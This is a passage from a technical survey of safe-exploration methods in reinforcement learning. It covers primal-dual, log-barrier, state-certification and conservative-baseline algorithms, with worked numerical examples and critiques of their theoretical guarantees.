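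An agent could achieve this average cost by storing all ten policies and picking one at random before each episode, but it would sometimes pick the one with a cost of 8. The last policy alone is not guaranteed to achieve this average. If the robot's return rose in proportion to its speed, the run would oscillate forever, even with an acceptable average cost.

C-PG, the method of Montenegro and colleagues, does have a guarantee for the last policy. It adds a small term to the multiplier's update:

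$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(J_c(\theta) - d - \omega\lambda)\}.$$

The multiplier now decays slightly at each step, which helps training converge. The decay also leaves a small permanent violation, because the multiplier stops changing only when the excess cost offsets the decay. With $\omega = 0.1$, the robot's cost settles at 6.36. Montenegro and colleagues bound the expected violation by $4\epsilon + \omega\|\lambda^*\|$, where $\epsilon$ measures how far training still is from convergence, and suggest tightening the limit to compensate. In the example, lowering the limit to 5.6 brings the cost to exactly 6.

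The leak $\omega$ has to shrink with $\epsilon$ to bring both the violation and the loss of return down to the order of $\epsilon$. C-PG then needs between $\epsilon^{-4}$ and $\epsilon^{-6}$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, depending on how strongly the task rules out bad local optima. These rates don't grow with the number of states or actions, and they also hold for several constraints. However, the guarantee limits the violation only for the final policy, and earlier policies may break the constraint by any amount.

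In a test on a grid world with walls, C-PG used ten episodes per update for 3,000 updates and reached the goal of the constrained problem with fewer episodes than two earlier primal-dual methods. One of them, NPG-PD, needed more than 196 extra episodes per update to estimate the values of all states and actions.

### Noise in the actions or in the parameters

C-PG can explore by adding noise to each action, or by adding noise to the policy's parameters at the start of each episode and then acting deterministically until the end. In both cases, a designer may want to switch the noise off after training because real machines often need predictable behaviour.

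The bound on the return lost to noise, $\Lambda\sqrt d\,\sigma$, also applies to costs. A policy that stays within its cost limit with noise can therefore exceed that limit when the noise is removed. If $\Lambda\sqrt d$ is 5 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, removing the noise may change the cost by up to 0.5, so the noisy policy's cost needs to be at least 0.5 below the limit.

When the noise is in the parameters, $d$ is the number of parameters instead of the number of action dimensions. A robot with 6 motors and a linear policy that takes 17 sensor readings as input has 102 parameters, so $\sqrt d$ is about 10 instead of 2.4. But $\Lambda$ grows with episode length when the noise is in the actions. Parameter noise therefore suits long tasks with small policies, and action noise suits large networks.

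The multiplier also makes the gradient harder to estimate. For one constraint, the variance bound is proportional to $(1+\lambda)^2/(N\sigma^2)$, so at $\lambda = 4$ it is 25 times as large as without a penalty. An agent that relies on a large multiplier therefore needs more episodes while it is trying to get back under the limit.

Montenegro and colleagues recommend shrinking $\sigma$ in proportion to $\epsilon$, which raises the number of episodes to between $\epsilon^{-6}$ and $\epsilon^{-8}$. Their bound for the noise-free policy still contains a constant error term, because $\sigma$ is multiplied by the largest Lagrange multiplier the algorithm allows, which grows as $1/\omega$ and cancels the decrease in $\sigma$. Shrinking $\sigma$ as fast as $\epsilon^2$ would remove this term, but by the same formula it would require between $\epsilon^{-8}$ and $\epsilon^{-10}$ episodes. They acknowledge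 that even shrinking $\sigma$ in proportion to $\epsilon$ may be impractical, since so little noise can slow learning.

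## Barrier methods that keep every policy feasible

The usual Lagrange multiplier starts to grow only after a policy has broken the limit. A logarithmic barrier acts earlier. It adds a term to the objective that falls without limit as the constraint margin shrinks to zero. Let $F(\theta)$ be the quantity that the agent maximises, such as an exploration bonus, and let $m(\theta) = J(\theta) - J_{\min}$ be the margin above a return floor. The agent then maximises

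$$B(\theta) = F(\theta) + w \log m(\theta),$$

where the barrier weight $w$ is a small positive number. The gradient of this objective is

$$\nabla B = \nabla F + \frac{w}{m}\,\nabla J,$$

so $w/m$ takes the place of the multiplier. It depends only on the current margin, so it rises while the policy is still feasible.

### The barrier's pull near a return floor

This example reuses the one-step task with expected return $100 - 4\sigma^2$, a floor of 90 and the policy's entropy as the objective. The agent adjusts $\omega = \log\sigma$. The entropy has a constant gradient of 1 with respect to $\omega$, so without a barrier the agent would keep increasing $\omega$. The table shows the effect of a barrier with $w = 0.01$.

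| Margin | $\sigma$ | Barrier term | Barrier's pull on $\omega$ | Total gradient | Curvature of $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 0 | −0.18 | 0.82 | −3.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.573 | −0.023 | −1.98 | −0.98 | −396 |
| 0.01 | 1.580 | −0.046 | −19.98 | −18.98 | −39,960 |

The barrier term stays tiny, but its slope grows about tenfold each time the margin shrinks to a tenth. This slope balances the push toward a larger $\sigma$ at a margin of 0.196, where $\sigma$ is 1.566. The floor allows at most 1.581, so the barrier reduces exploration very little.

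The curvature grows about a hundredfold per row, so the step size has to shrink in proportion. Even a step size equal to the inverse of the local curvature can be too large, because the curvature rises along the step. At a margin of 1, this step size is 0.28, which would raise $\sigma$ to 1.88 and lower expected return to 85.8, below the floor. The logarithm is undefined there, so the barrier can't move the policy back above the floor.

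### A step that cannot cross the floor

Usmanova and several colleagues developed an algorithm called LB-SGD that chooses the step size to prevent this. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, adapted it to policy gradients and proved that, with high probability, every policy it produces is feasible. The agent must start from a policy that it knows to be feasible with some margin to spare. Each update then goes as follows:

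1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with the current policy. It estimates the margin from the average return and the gradients with GPOMDP.
2. It replaces the estimated margin by a lower confidence limit, which also allows for the bias from cutting episodes short.
3. It estimates how fast return changes along the planned direction and takes an upper confidence limit on this slope.
4. It computes the largest step size that meets two limits, and moves.

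It stops when the estimated gradient of $B$ is no longer than $w/2$.

The first of the two limits protects the floor. Let $L$ be the smoothness constant of expected return and $g$ the size of the slope along the update. The parameters may move a distance of at most

$$\|\Delta\| \le \frac{m}{\sqrt{Lm} + 2g}.$$

A move of this length lowers return by at most $g\|\Delta\| + L\|\Delta\|^2/2$. Substituting the formula shows that this is at most $m/2$, so one update can use up at most half of the margin.

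The second limit keeps the step size below $1/L_B$, where

$$L_B = L + \frac{10Lw}{m} + \frac{8wg^2}{m^2}$$

bounds the curvature of $B$ over the whole step. In the example, $L$ is 40 in the feasible region. The permitted step sizes are 0.014 at a margin of 1, 0.00031 at 0.1 and 0.0000031 at 0.01. From a margin of 1, the agent moves to $\sigma = 1.518$ and keeps a margin of 0.79.

### Why the margin does not shrink to nothing

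An agent that loses half its margin at every update never crosses the floor, but it soon has almost no margin left. The proof has to exclude this. With one constraint and exact gradients the argument is short. An update along $\nabla B$ raises return, to first order, whenever

$$m < \frac{w\,\|\nabla J\|}{\|\nabla F\|},$$

because the barrier's pull then outweighs anything the objective can do. In the example this threshold is the balance point, 0.196. A single step can halve a margin that is just above it, but the next step raises the margin again, so it never falls below about 0.098.

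With several constraints, a step away from one limit can lead towards another. The proof therefore follows the product of all the small margins and shows that this product can't fall once the smallest margin is below a threshold proportional to $w$. For $p$ constraints and $T$ updates, every margin stays above $cw$ with probability at least $1 - pT\delta$, where

$$c = \left(\frac{\ell(1-\gamma)^2}{4G(1 + 4p/3)}\right)^p.$$

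$G$ bounds the length of $\nabla\log\pi$. The number $\ell$ comes from the assumption that, close to the limits, some direction always raises all the small margins at a rate of at least $\ell$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $G = \ell = 1$, the guaranteed margin is about $0.001w$ for one constraint and $5\times10^{-7}w$ for two.

Ni and Kamgarpour call the assumption trivial for a single constraint. With a return floor, however, it fails if there is a plateau just above the floor, where no small change to the policy raises return. Their other assumptions, which they need for convergence, rule out such plateaus if the policy class is rich enough. When the assumption fails, the margin can shrink to the order of $e^{-1/w}$, and the batch size in their analysis grows as $e^{4/w}$, which is about $2\times10^{17}$ episodes at $w = 0.1$.

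### The number of episodes

Small margins require many episodes even when the assumption holds. The margin is in the denominator of the barrier's gradient, so an error $e$ in the margin changes the gradient by about $wge/m^2$. The proof requires the total gradient error to stay within $w/4$, which means $e \le m^2/(4g)$ at best. The number of episodes is proportional to $1/e^2$ and therefore to $1/m^4$, so halving the margin multiplies the batch size by 16.

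Suppose the reward in the example is $100 - 4a^2$. At the balance point for $w = 0.01$, the agent needs about 800 million episodes per update to reduce the standard error of the margin to the required level, compared with 80,000 for $w = 0.1$. The larger weight leaves the agent with $\sigma = 1.44$ instead of 1.57, which seems a small sacrifice.

To come within about $\epsilon$ of the best feasible policy, LB-SGD sets $w = \epsilon$ and needs roughly $\epsilon^{-2}$ updates of $\epsilon^{-4}$ episodes each, or $\epsilon^{-6}$ episodes in total. The best earlier method in the LB-SGD paper's comparison that also works without a simulator needs $\epsilon^{-4}$ episodes, but it satisfies the constraints only on average over training. Ignoring constants, at $\epsilon = 0.1$ LB-SGD needs a million episodes and the earlier method needs 10,000. The constants are not small, though, since the bound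 for one constraint contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-22}$, which is $10^{22}$ at $\gamma = 0.9$.

Unlike the feasibility guarantee, the result on the final policy also requires the policy to keep exploring. A softmax policy violates this condition as it becomes deterministic, so the designer has to restrict its parameters.

Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD on a 6 × 6 grid with two penalised regions, $w = 0.01$ and 3,000 episodes per update. They compared it with a primal-dual method and with interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), which uses the same barrier with a fixed step size. All three remained feasible, but the other two needed their step sizes tuned by hand. After 4,000 updates, or 12 million episodes, LB-SGD was about 0.02 from the limit, while the primal-dual method was 0.5 away. A well-tuned IPO learned faster than LB-SGD and came closer to the best return.

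The test does not demonstrate the guarantee. With a penalty of 10 per step and $\gamma = 0.7$, Hoeffding's inequality locates the margin only to within about 0.8 at 95% confidence with 3,000 episodes, which is too imprecise to certify a margin of 0.02. The paper also notes that any of the three methods may occasionally produce an infeasible policy. When that happens, it proposes going back to an earlier policy, collecting more episodes and taking a shorter step.

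### Covering the policies tried only for exploration

LB-SGD explores through the randomness of the current policy. Other methods also run slightly altered copies of the policy to see which changes help, and those copies can be unsafe even when the current policy is safe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the barrier method to cover these copies. In its setting, people judge the agent's outputs, and the agent never observes a reward. The agent has to become more helpful while keeping its expected harmlessness above a limit.

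The algorithm, ZO-LBPG, first estimates the margin. It runs the current policy, and several evaluators judge whether each output is acceptable. A known formula, usually the logistic function, relates the share of evaluators who accept an output to its margin. With the logistic function, an output that 73% of evaluators accept is about 1 above the limit.

To estimate the gradients, the agent shifts its $d$ parameters by a small distance $h$ in a random direction $v_n$, runs the shifted policy and asks evaluators to compare the two outputs. From their votes it infers the difference in return $D_n$. Over $N$ such pairs, the estimate is

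$$\hat g = \frac{d}{hN}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D_n v_n.$$

Each pair of runs uses its own direction. Earlier methods of this kind used one direction for all pairs in an update, which gives the right gradient on average but can be far off in any single update. Both runs in a pair also share the same random numbers, so they are identical until the two policies choose different actions. This makes $D_n$ much less noisy.

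The step size follows the same rule as in LB-SGD. If expected harmlessness changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in parameter space, then a shift of $h \le cw/(2K)$ uses at most half of the guaranteed margin $cw$. The constant $c$ differs slightly from the one above but also shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. With probability at least $1 - T\delta$, every main policy has a margin of at least $cw$ and every shifted policy has at least $cw/2$.

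The theorem assumes a feasible starting policy with a known margin, known smoothness bounds, a known link between votes and returns, and the same condition on directions near the limits. ZO-LBPG needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-6} + d^3\epsilon^{-5}$ episodes and $\epsilon^{-8} + d^5\epsilon^{-7}$ human judgments. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the leading terms do not depend on $d$. But these terms dominate only at very high accuracy, which for $d = 8$ parameters means $\epsilon$ below 0.002 for the episodes and 0.00003 for the judgments.

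An experiment compared ZO-LBPG with a primal-dual method on a small synthetic problem with 6 states, 3 actions and 3 constraints, using simulated evaluators, 2,000 updates and ten runs.

| Method and feedback | Infeasible main policies | Smallest margin of any shifted policy | Gap to best feasible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG, low noise | 0% | 0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG, high noise | 0% | 0.048 | 0.93 |
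| Primal-dual, low noise | 66.6% | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual, high noise | 68.9% | −0.242 | 0.18 |

The starting policy had a gap of 1.44. With low noise, ZO-LBPG closed about 60% of it, using 1.3 billion simulated judgments per run. Doubling the number of pairs reduced the remaining gap to 0.48, which means much of the lost return comes from noisy gradient estimates.

The absence of violations is an empirical result. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 2,000 updates, $1 - T\delta$ is −99, so the theorem gives no guarantee. A 95% guarantee for the whole run would take just a little over twice as many samples, because the confidence limits depend on $\delta$ only through the square root of a logarithm.

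The smoothness bounds are a bigger problem. The experiment used a smoothness constant of 0.5, based on curvature measured during the runs, whereas the formula gives about 89. The shift $h$ was between 0.05 and 0.5, but with three constraints the theorem would allow at most about $10^{-8}$, even under favourable assumptions. With a shift that small, the two policies would almost never act differently.

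A second experiment trained 8 parameters attached to a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for 300 updates. ZO-LBPG raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 with no negative margin estimates. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies had negative estimated margins. Each shifted policy produced only one output, which was enough to check the average margin of the shifted policies but not the margin of each policy.

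### Certifying states instead of policies

All of these guarantees concern averages over episodes. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) instead requires safety at every step. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, uses neither a barrier nor a policy gradient. It suits problems like driving a rover over unfamiliar ground, where the agent knows exactly where each move will take it but not which places are safe.

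Each state $s$ has an unknown safety value $q(s)$, which must be at least a threshold $q_{\min}$. The agent gets a noisy measurement wherever it goes and estimates $q(s)$ by averaging the measurements taken within a distance $b$ of $s$. If safety values change by at most $K$ per unit of distance, now in the state space, the error is at most $Kb$ plus a noise term that shrinks with more data. A state $s'$ whose lower confidence limit is $l(s')$ then certifies another state $s$ if

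$$l(s') - K\,\|s - s'\| \ge q_{\min}.$$

In the grid experiments, $K = 0.08$ and $b = 1$. On a grid of 400 cells, ten nearby measurements give an error limit of about 0.14. The estimate must exceed the threshold by about 0.22 before a neighbouring cell can be certified. The agent enters a certified cell only if it can reach the cell and get back through other certified cells. Starting from a known safe area, it goes to the most uncertain cell from which the area might grow. Once the uncertainty is low enough, it starts collecting reward inside the certified area.

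With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state the agent visits during the entire run is safe, so the failure probability does not accumulate over updates. The final policy comes within $2\bar\beta/(1-\gamma)$ of the best safe policy, where $\bar\beta$ is the target error limit and must exceed $Kb$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted gap is more than 16, while a reward of 1 per step would give a discounted return of 100.

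Earlier methods of this type used Gaussian processes, statistical models whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. CoLSAFE-MDP keeps running sums for each cell and updates only the cells near a new measurement, so the time per measurement stays constant. On a 40 × 40 map of Martian terrain, it explored in 0.79 seconds with no violations, compared with 10.73 seconds and one violation for a Gaussian-process method. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified safe states for CoLSAFE-MDP and 674 for the other method. But the map has only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 can't be a count of distinct safe cells. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that CoLSAFE-MDP needs more measurements than its predecessors.

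For a rover with a map, this is a stronger guarantee than a floor on expected return, which a policy can meet even if some episodes end badly. It does not extend easily to the problems people use policy gradients for. A robot arm with six joints and 20 positions per joint has 64 million states before counting velocities, and the agent would have to predict each movement exactly.

### A safe start and known smoothness

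None of the three methods can find its first safe policy or state. A randomly initialised network will often be infeasible, and then the barrier objective isn't defined. The designer needs a working controller or a pretrained model to start from, and some evidence of its margin. In the language-model experiment, Chen and colleagues chose the threshold and the starting parameters so that the initial margin was about 0.89. Starting closer to the limit would have required shorter steps and larger batches from the first update.

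Smoothness bounds are harder to obtain. If the bound is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. On the Martian map, $K = 0.08$ means a cell with a slope of 29° has no neighbour flatter than about 25°. Where the slope changes faster than this, CoLSAFE-MDP could certify a cell that is too steep. For policy gradients, the formulas give valid bounds, but these can be too loose to use, as in the synthetic experiment. Measuring the curvature instead makes the barrier methods usable, but the agent then has to judge the safety of untried policies from measurements of earlier ones.

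## Exploring within a margin of a trusted policy

Many machines and services already run on an acceptable policy, such as a hand-tuned controller or a shop's current pricing rule. In conservative exploration, the agent falls back on this trusted policy $\pi_b$ whenever a new policy looks too risky. The agent must meet the cumulative condition, which requires a total expected return of at least $(1-\alpha)\,k\,J(\pi_b)$ after $k$ episodes.

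Suppose the trusted policy earns 10 per episode and $\alpha = 0.1$, so the condition requires 9 per episode. Each trusted episode then adds 1 to the agent's budget. An exploratory policy that might earn nothing could use up 9, so the agent needs nine trusted episodes for each exploratory one. It needs less budget as it learns more about the new policy. If it can show that the policy earns at least 7, an exploratory episode uses at most 2. A policy that earns at least 9 uses none of the budget, and one that earns 12 adds 3.

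### From bandits to reinforcement learning

The idea comes from bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, but its choices do not affect later rewards. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) models a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed level at all times. Earlier work had required this only at one given future time. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to rewards that depend on known features of each action. These algorithms take the action that an ordinary bandit algorithm selects only if the total reward would stay above the required level even under a pessimistic estimate of that action's reward.

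A bandit agent can guarantee a minimum total for the rewards it actually collects. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) does this by assuming that the trusted action gives a known constant reward. If no reward is negative, the agent can add up what it has collected and explore only when its total would still meet the minimum after a reward of zero.

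In 2020 Garcelon and colleagues brought conservative exploration to reinforcement learning, where actions have lasting effects. In a task that never restarts, an exploratory policy may leave the agent in a bad state, and the trusted policy may not rebuild the budget from there. For example, an agent that has emptied a warehouse cannot earn the usual income until it restocks. Their algorithm, CUCRL2, subtracts an allowance for bad starting states whenever it changes policy. It keeps a set of models of the environment that fit the data, picks the policy that is best under the most favourable model, and tests that policy under the least favourable one.

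The bound on time spent with the trusted policy grows as $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, but is constant in simple bandits. If every episode restarts from the same state, bad starting states are no longer a problem and the bound grows only logarithmically. Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a stock-ordering task where the trusted policy earned 0.565 per step and the best possible policy 0.603. In 100 runs, CUCRL2 never broke the condition during the first 15,000 steps. The same learner without the test broke it often, especially when $\alpha$ was small.

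### COPTIMIST

CUCRL2 needs a table of all states and actions. COPTIMIST, which Daoudi and colleagues published in 2023, evaluates policies from whole episodes instead, so it also works with continuous states and actions. It adds a safety test to OPTIMIST, an earlier algorithm by Papini and colleagues. Azize and Gaizi, who also worked on COPTIMIST, had proposed a forerunner in *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (2021).

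Before episode $k$, the agent has $k-1$ episodes from the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{k-1}$. It estimates the expected return of any policy $\pi$ by reweighting them:

$$\hat J_k(\pi) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\min\{C_k,\, w_i\}\,R(\tau_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(\tau_i\mid\pi)}{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}p(\tau_i\mid\pi_j)}.$$

The environment's unknown probabilities cancel out of the weight $w_i$. The average in the denominator keeps weights moderate for policies the agent has used often. For example, if the agent has used $\pi$ in a quarter of its episodes, no weight for $\pi$ can exceed 4. The cap $C_k$ limits the influence of rare episodes with huge weights. Because returns are non-negative, capping makes the estimate too low on average, but this bias fades as $C_k$ rises with more data.

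Let $v$ be the average squared weight, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible return and $\delta_k$ the failure probability for episode $k$. If $v$ is finite, the error limit is

$$e_k(\pi) = R_{\max}\left(\sqrt2 + \tfrac43\right)\sqrt{\frac{v\,\log(1/\delta_k)}{k-1}}.$$

Each episode then goes as follows:

1. The agent picks the policy with the highest optimistic value, $\hat J_k(\pi) + e_k(\pi)$. A policy can come out on top because its estimate is high or because the agent knows little about it.
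2. It tests this policy pessimistically, together with all the earlier ones:

$$\sum_{l=1}^{k}\big[\hat J_k(\pi_l) - e_k(\pi_l)\big] \ge (1-\alpha)\,k\,J(\pi_b).$$

3. If the test succeeds, the agent runs the new policy. Otherwise it runs the trusted one.
4. It adds the episode to its data in either case.

The proof covers a slightly different test. This test counts episodes that run the trusted policy at their known value, and for each exploratory policy it keeps the estimate from the episode in which the agent chose that policy.

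If $J(\pi_b)$ is unknown, the agent replaces it with an upper confidence limit. This can be needlessly strict, as Cheng (2026) shows for bandits in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*. Suppose the agent estimates both policies' returns at 10, and both estimates share the same unknown error of up to 1. With separate limits, the agent compares a worst case of 9 for the new policy with a requirement of $0.9 \times 11 = 9.9$, so the test fails. But a shared error moves both returns together, so the new policy is always at least 0.9 above its requirement. In Cheng's experiments, bounding this difference directly led to far fewer fallbacks.

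### What the COPTIMIST theorem requires

Let $\Delta_b$ be the gap between the best policy's expected return and the trusted policy's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, COPTIMIST meets the cumulative condition in every episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its total shortfall against the best policy over $K$ episodes is at most

$$\sqrt K + \frac{\Delta_b}{\alpha J(\pi_b)\,\big(\alpha J(\pi_b) + \Delta_b\big)}.$$

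OPTIMIST would lose $\sqrt K$ even without a safety test. The fraction is the additional loss from the test, and it grows only logarithmically with $K$ because the agent eventually stops needing to fall back on the trusted policy. If the trusted policy has a return of 10 and the best one 12, tightening $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this additional loss by about 14.

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and non-negative, that the trusted policy is not already optimal, and that return changes at a limited rate as the parameters vary within a bounded region. It also assumes that the agent can find the policy with the highest optimistic value. COPTIMIST looks for this policy by searching the whole policy class instead of following a gradient, and this search is hard when there are many parameters. A practical variant searches a grid that becomes finer over time. With the grid that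 Daoudi and colleagues used in one experiment, the bound on the return lost to caution grows as $K^{2/3}$.

The most demanding assumption is that $v$ stays bounded for every policy the agent might choose. Even when $v$ is bounded, the error limits are wide. With 100 policies, $v = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit after 1,000 episodes is still 58% of the largest possible return.

Over long episodes, $v$ can become enormous, as with SVRPG's importance weights. If two Gaussian policies differ by half a standard deviation in every action, $v$ is about $4\times10^{32}$ after 300 steps. The COPTIMIST experiments avoid this with parameter noise. The weight then compares only the probabilities of the parameters drawn for each episode, so $v$ depends on the number of parameters instead of the episode's length. The method is workable with two parameters, but with 10,000, each shifted by a tenth of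 a standard deviation, $v$ is $e^{100}$.

On a small grid world, both COPTIMIST and a conservative algorithm for tabular problems always met the condition, and the tabular one learned faster. In the other test, Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The trusted policy earned 17 and $\alpha$ was 0.5, so the agent had to average only 8.5. The theoretical error limits were so wide that Daoudi and colleagues cut them off at 20; with a cut-off of 100, learning took more than 5,000 episodes. With the lower cut-off, COPTIMIST did almost as well as OPTIMIST and never broke the condition, while OPTIMIST broke it for a while. However, the theorem does not cover error limits cut off by hand.

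### Replacing importance weights with a learned evaluator

For neural networks, Daoudi and colleagues keep the test and the fallback but replace the other parts. Any learning algorithm, including REINFORCE, can propose the next policy. A separate network predicts that policy's return from stored data by fitted Q-evaluation, which needs no importance weights. For each state and action, the network learns to match its prediction to the observed reward plus its prediction for the next state under the new policy.

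The agent also needs to know how wrong the prediction could be. One option is to repeat the evaluation on resampled versions of the data and use the spread of the results to set a lower limit. Another is to train several evaluators on different subsets and use

$$\text{mean prediction} - \lambda \times \text{standard deviation of the predictions},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the degree of pessimism. Evaluators that agree with each other can still all be wrong, so this version has no guarantee.

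On Cart-Pole, with resampling and three runs, the conservative agent stayed close to the trusted policy early on and still reached the maximum return, while the ordinary learner at first fell far below the required return. On two simulated robots, a conservative version of SAC with five evaluators was safe most of the time. Daoudi and colleagues used $\lambda = 5$ for one robot but only 1 for the other, because the second needed more exploration to learn. They also had to set a stricter condition than they wanted to enforce, since the evaluators tended to overestimate returns. The strictness of the safety test therefore depended partly on how much exploration the agent needed to learn, which a designer could not safely find out by trial on a real machine.

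### Testing a candidate on past data

An agent can also avoid a budget altogether by proving that a policy is good enough before running it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived a lower confidence limit on a policy's expected return from episodes of other policies. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), they built a learning algorithm around it. The user sets a return floor and a failure probability $\delta$, and the algorithm does the following:

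1. It puts a fifth of the stored episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It searches the training set for a candidate that should earn a high return and pass the coming test.
3. It computes a lower confidence limit on the candidate's return from the test set.
4. If this limit is above the floor, it returns the candidate. If not, it reports that it found no solution.

The algorithm must use the test set for only one test. If it tested two bad policies on the same data, the chance of approving at least one could reach $2\delta$, and searching through thousands would make the test meaningless.

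Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to compute the limit, using artificial data with the occasional very large values that importance weighting tends to produce. At a permitted error rate of 5%, an inequality that needs no extra assumptions made no errors in 100,000 trials, so it was far too cautious. Student's t-test, which assumes that averages follow a normal distribution, was too cautious with small samples, but its error rate approached 5% with large ones. A form of resampling had an error rate near 5% at every sample size. Neither the t-test nor resampling strictly guarantees an error rate of at most 5%.

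The guarantee applies to one round of improvement. The original paper gave an upper bound of $2\delta$ on the error probability over $k$ rounds, but Thomas corrected the bound to $k\delta$ in a 2017 erratum. With $\delta = 0.05$, the chance of approving at least one bad policy in ten rounds could be as high as 50%.

Unlike COPTIMIST, this method requires each new policy to meet the floor without counting earlier returns toward it. But it never runs a policy just to gather information about that policy. If the old policies never took an action, the algorithm cannot learn from their data that the action is good, and it may keep reporting no solution. Garcelon and colleagues make the same criticism of learning from a trusted policy's data in general.

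### Mixing a new policy with a safe one

A mixture lets the agent start using a policy that it cannot yet certify. At the start of each episode, the agent runs the new policy $\pi'$ with probability $\beta$ and a safe policy $\pi_s$ otherwise, then keeps to its choice until the end. Expected return is then exactly linear in $\beta$:

$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) = (1-\beta)\,J(\pi_s) + \beta\,J(\pi').$$

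If the safe policy is $m$ above the floor and the new one is at most $h$ below it, the mixture meets the floor whenever

$$\beta \le \frac{m}{m+h}.$$

If the floor is 90 and the safe policy earns 95, a new policy that might earn nothing can have a weight of 5%. Once the agent knows that the new policy earns at least 70, the weight can rise to 20%.

This does not work if the agent chooses between the policies again at every action. Suppose an episode has two moves, and the agent earns 10 for going left twice or right twice and nothing otherwise. A policy that always goes left earns 10, as does one that always goes right, and so does choosing between them once per episode. Tossing a fair coin to choose before each move earns only 5 on average. Conservative policy iteration mixes policies at every action, which is why its guarantee includes a penalty term. Thomas and colleagues use the same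 kind of mixture to keep candidates close to the old policy, but they test the mixture itself.

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) combines once-per-episode mixtures with training in a simulator that covers a family of related tasks. For a representative set of these tasks, the agent learns nearly optimal policies and predicts their returns and constraint values. It also learns one policy that is safe in every task, with some margin. On an unknown task from the same family, the agent starts with the safe policy and tries the nearly optimal policies in order of predicted return. It discards a policy if the results differ too much from the predictions. Otherwise, it raises the policy's weight in the mixture in steps.

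With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a safe policy whose return is 1 above the limit, the first weight is about 5%. The weight approaches 1 exponentially fast as results accumulate. With high probability, every mixture is feasible. The number of samples grows as $\epsilon^{-2}$, compared with $\epsilon^{-6}$ for LB-SGD, the barrier method that learns without a simulator. The number of samples also grows with the number of tasks needed to represent the family, so the simulator helps little if the tasks vary widely.

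Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method on ten 7 × 7 grid-world tasks that differed in how often a move went astray. All the methods they compared stayed safe, and theirs lost about half as much reward while learning as the next best. The theory requires the tasks to be much more alike than this test suggests. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a margin of 1, the simulated tasks must match the real one to within about 0.00065 in every reward and transition probability. A mixture also meets the floor only on average, so the safe episodes cannot undo the damage if the new policy breaks the robot in one episode.

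### What a cumulative budget permits

The cumulative condition has the same weakness, and it gets worse with time. After 900 trusted episodes in the opening example, the agent has a budget of 900 and could earn nothing for the next 100 episodes without violating the condition. The condition even allows a crash with a return of −500 after 509 trusted episodes. It suits settings like a shop, where good weeks make up for bad ones.

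Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, instead require every single action to earn at least $1-\alpha$ times the trusted action's expected reward. Their agent explores by blending the trusted action $a_b$ with a random one, $\zeta$:

$$a = (1-\rho)\,a_b + \rho\,\zeta.$$

Reward is linear in the action here, so a small enough $\rho$ limits the loss from every blended action, unlike a coin toss between policies. If $\alpha = 0.1$, the trusted action earns 10 and the random one could earn as little as −10, $\rho$ can be at most 0.05. The method relies on linear rewards and on actions that the agent can average, such as doses or motor commands.

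Another remedy limits the total loss, which a fixed margin allows to grow in proportion to the number of episodes. At $\alpha = 0.1$, an agent whose trusted policy earns 10 per episode may lose 1,000 over 1,000 episodes and 10,000 over 10,000. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents DUET, a bandit algorithm whose expected total loss against the trusted policy grows only as the logarithm of time. DUET starts by mixing the trusted policy and a new one equally. It doubles the new policy's weight when the trusted one has clearly fallen behind the best fixed action, and starts again more cautiously when the new policy does too badly.

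DUET requires a trusted policy that has some chance of trying every basic option, so that trusted rounds also provide information. Hu and colleagues prove that without this requirement, keeping the loss against the trusted policy logarithmic can make the loss against the best action grow almost linearly with time. Their limit holds only on average over possible runs, while COPTIMIST's holds with high probability throughout a single run.

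### Learning from comparisons

Sometimes the agent receives only people's choices between two options instead of rewards. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) adapts the budget to this case. In each round, the agent shows a user two items and observes which one the user prefers. Each item $x$ has a hidden utility $f(x)$, and the user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(f(x)-f(y))})$.

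These choices depend only on differences in utility. Adding 100 to every utility would change nothing the agent can observe, so the agent may never find a useful lower limit for an item's utility. Deb and colleagues prove that the usual conservative bandit test can therefore make the agent lose utility at a constant rate forever, even if it knows the trusted items' utilities exactly. They instead score each item by its probability of beating the best available item, a probability of at most 0.5. The total score of the better item in each pair must stay above $1-\alpha$ times the trusted items' total.

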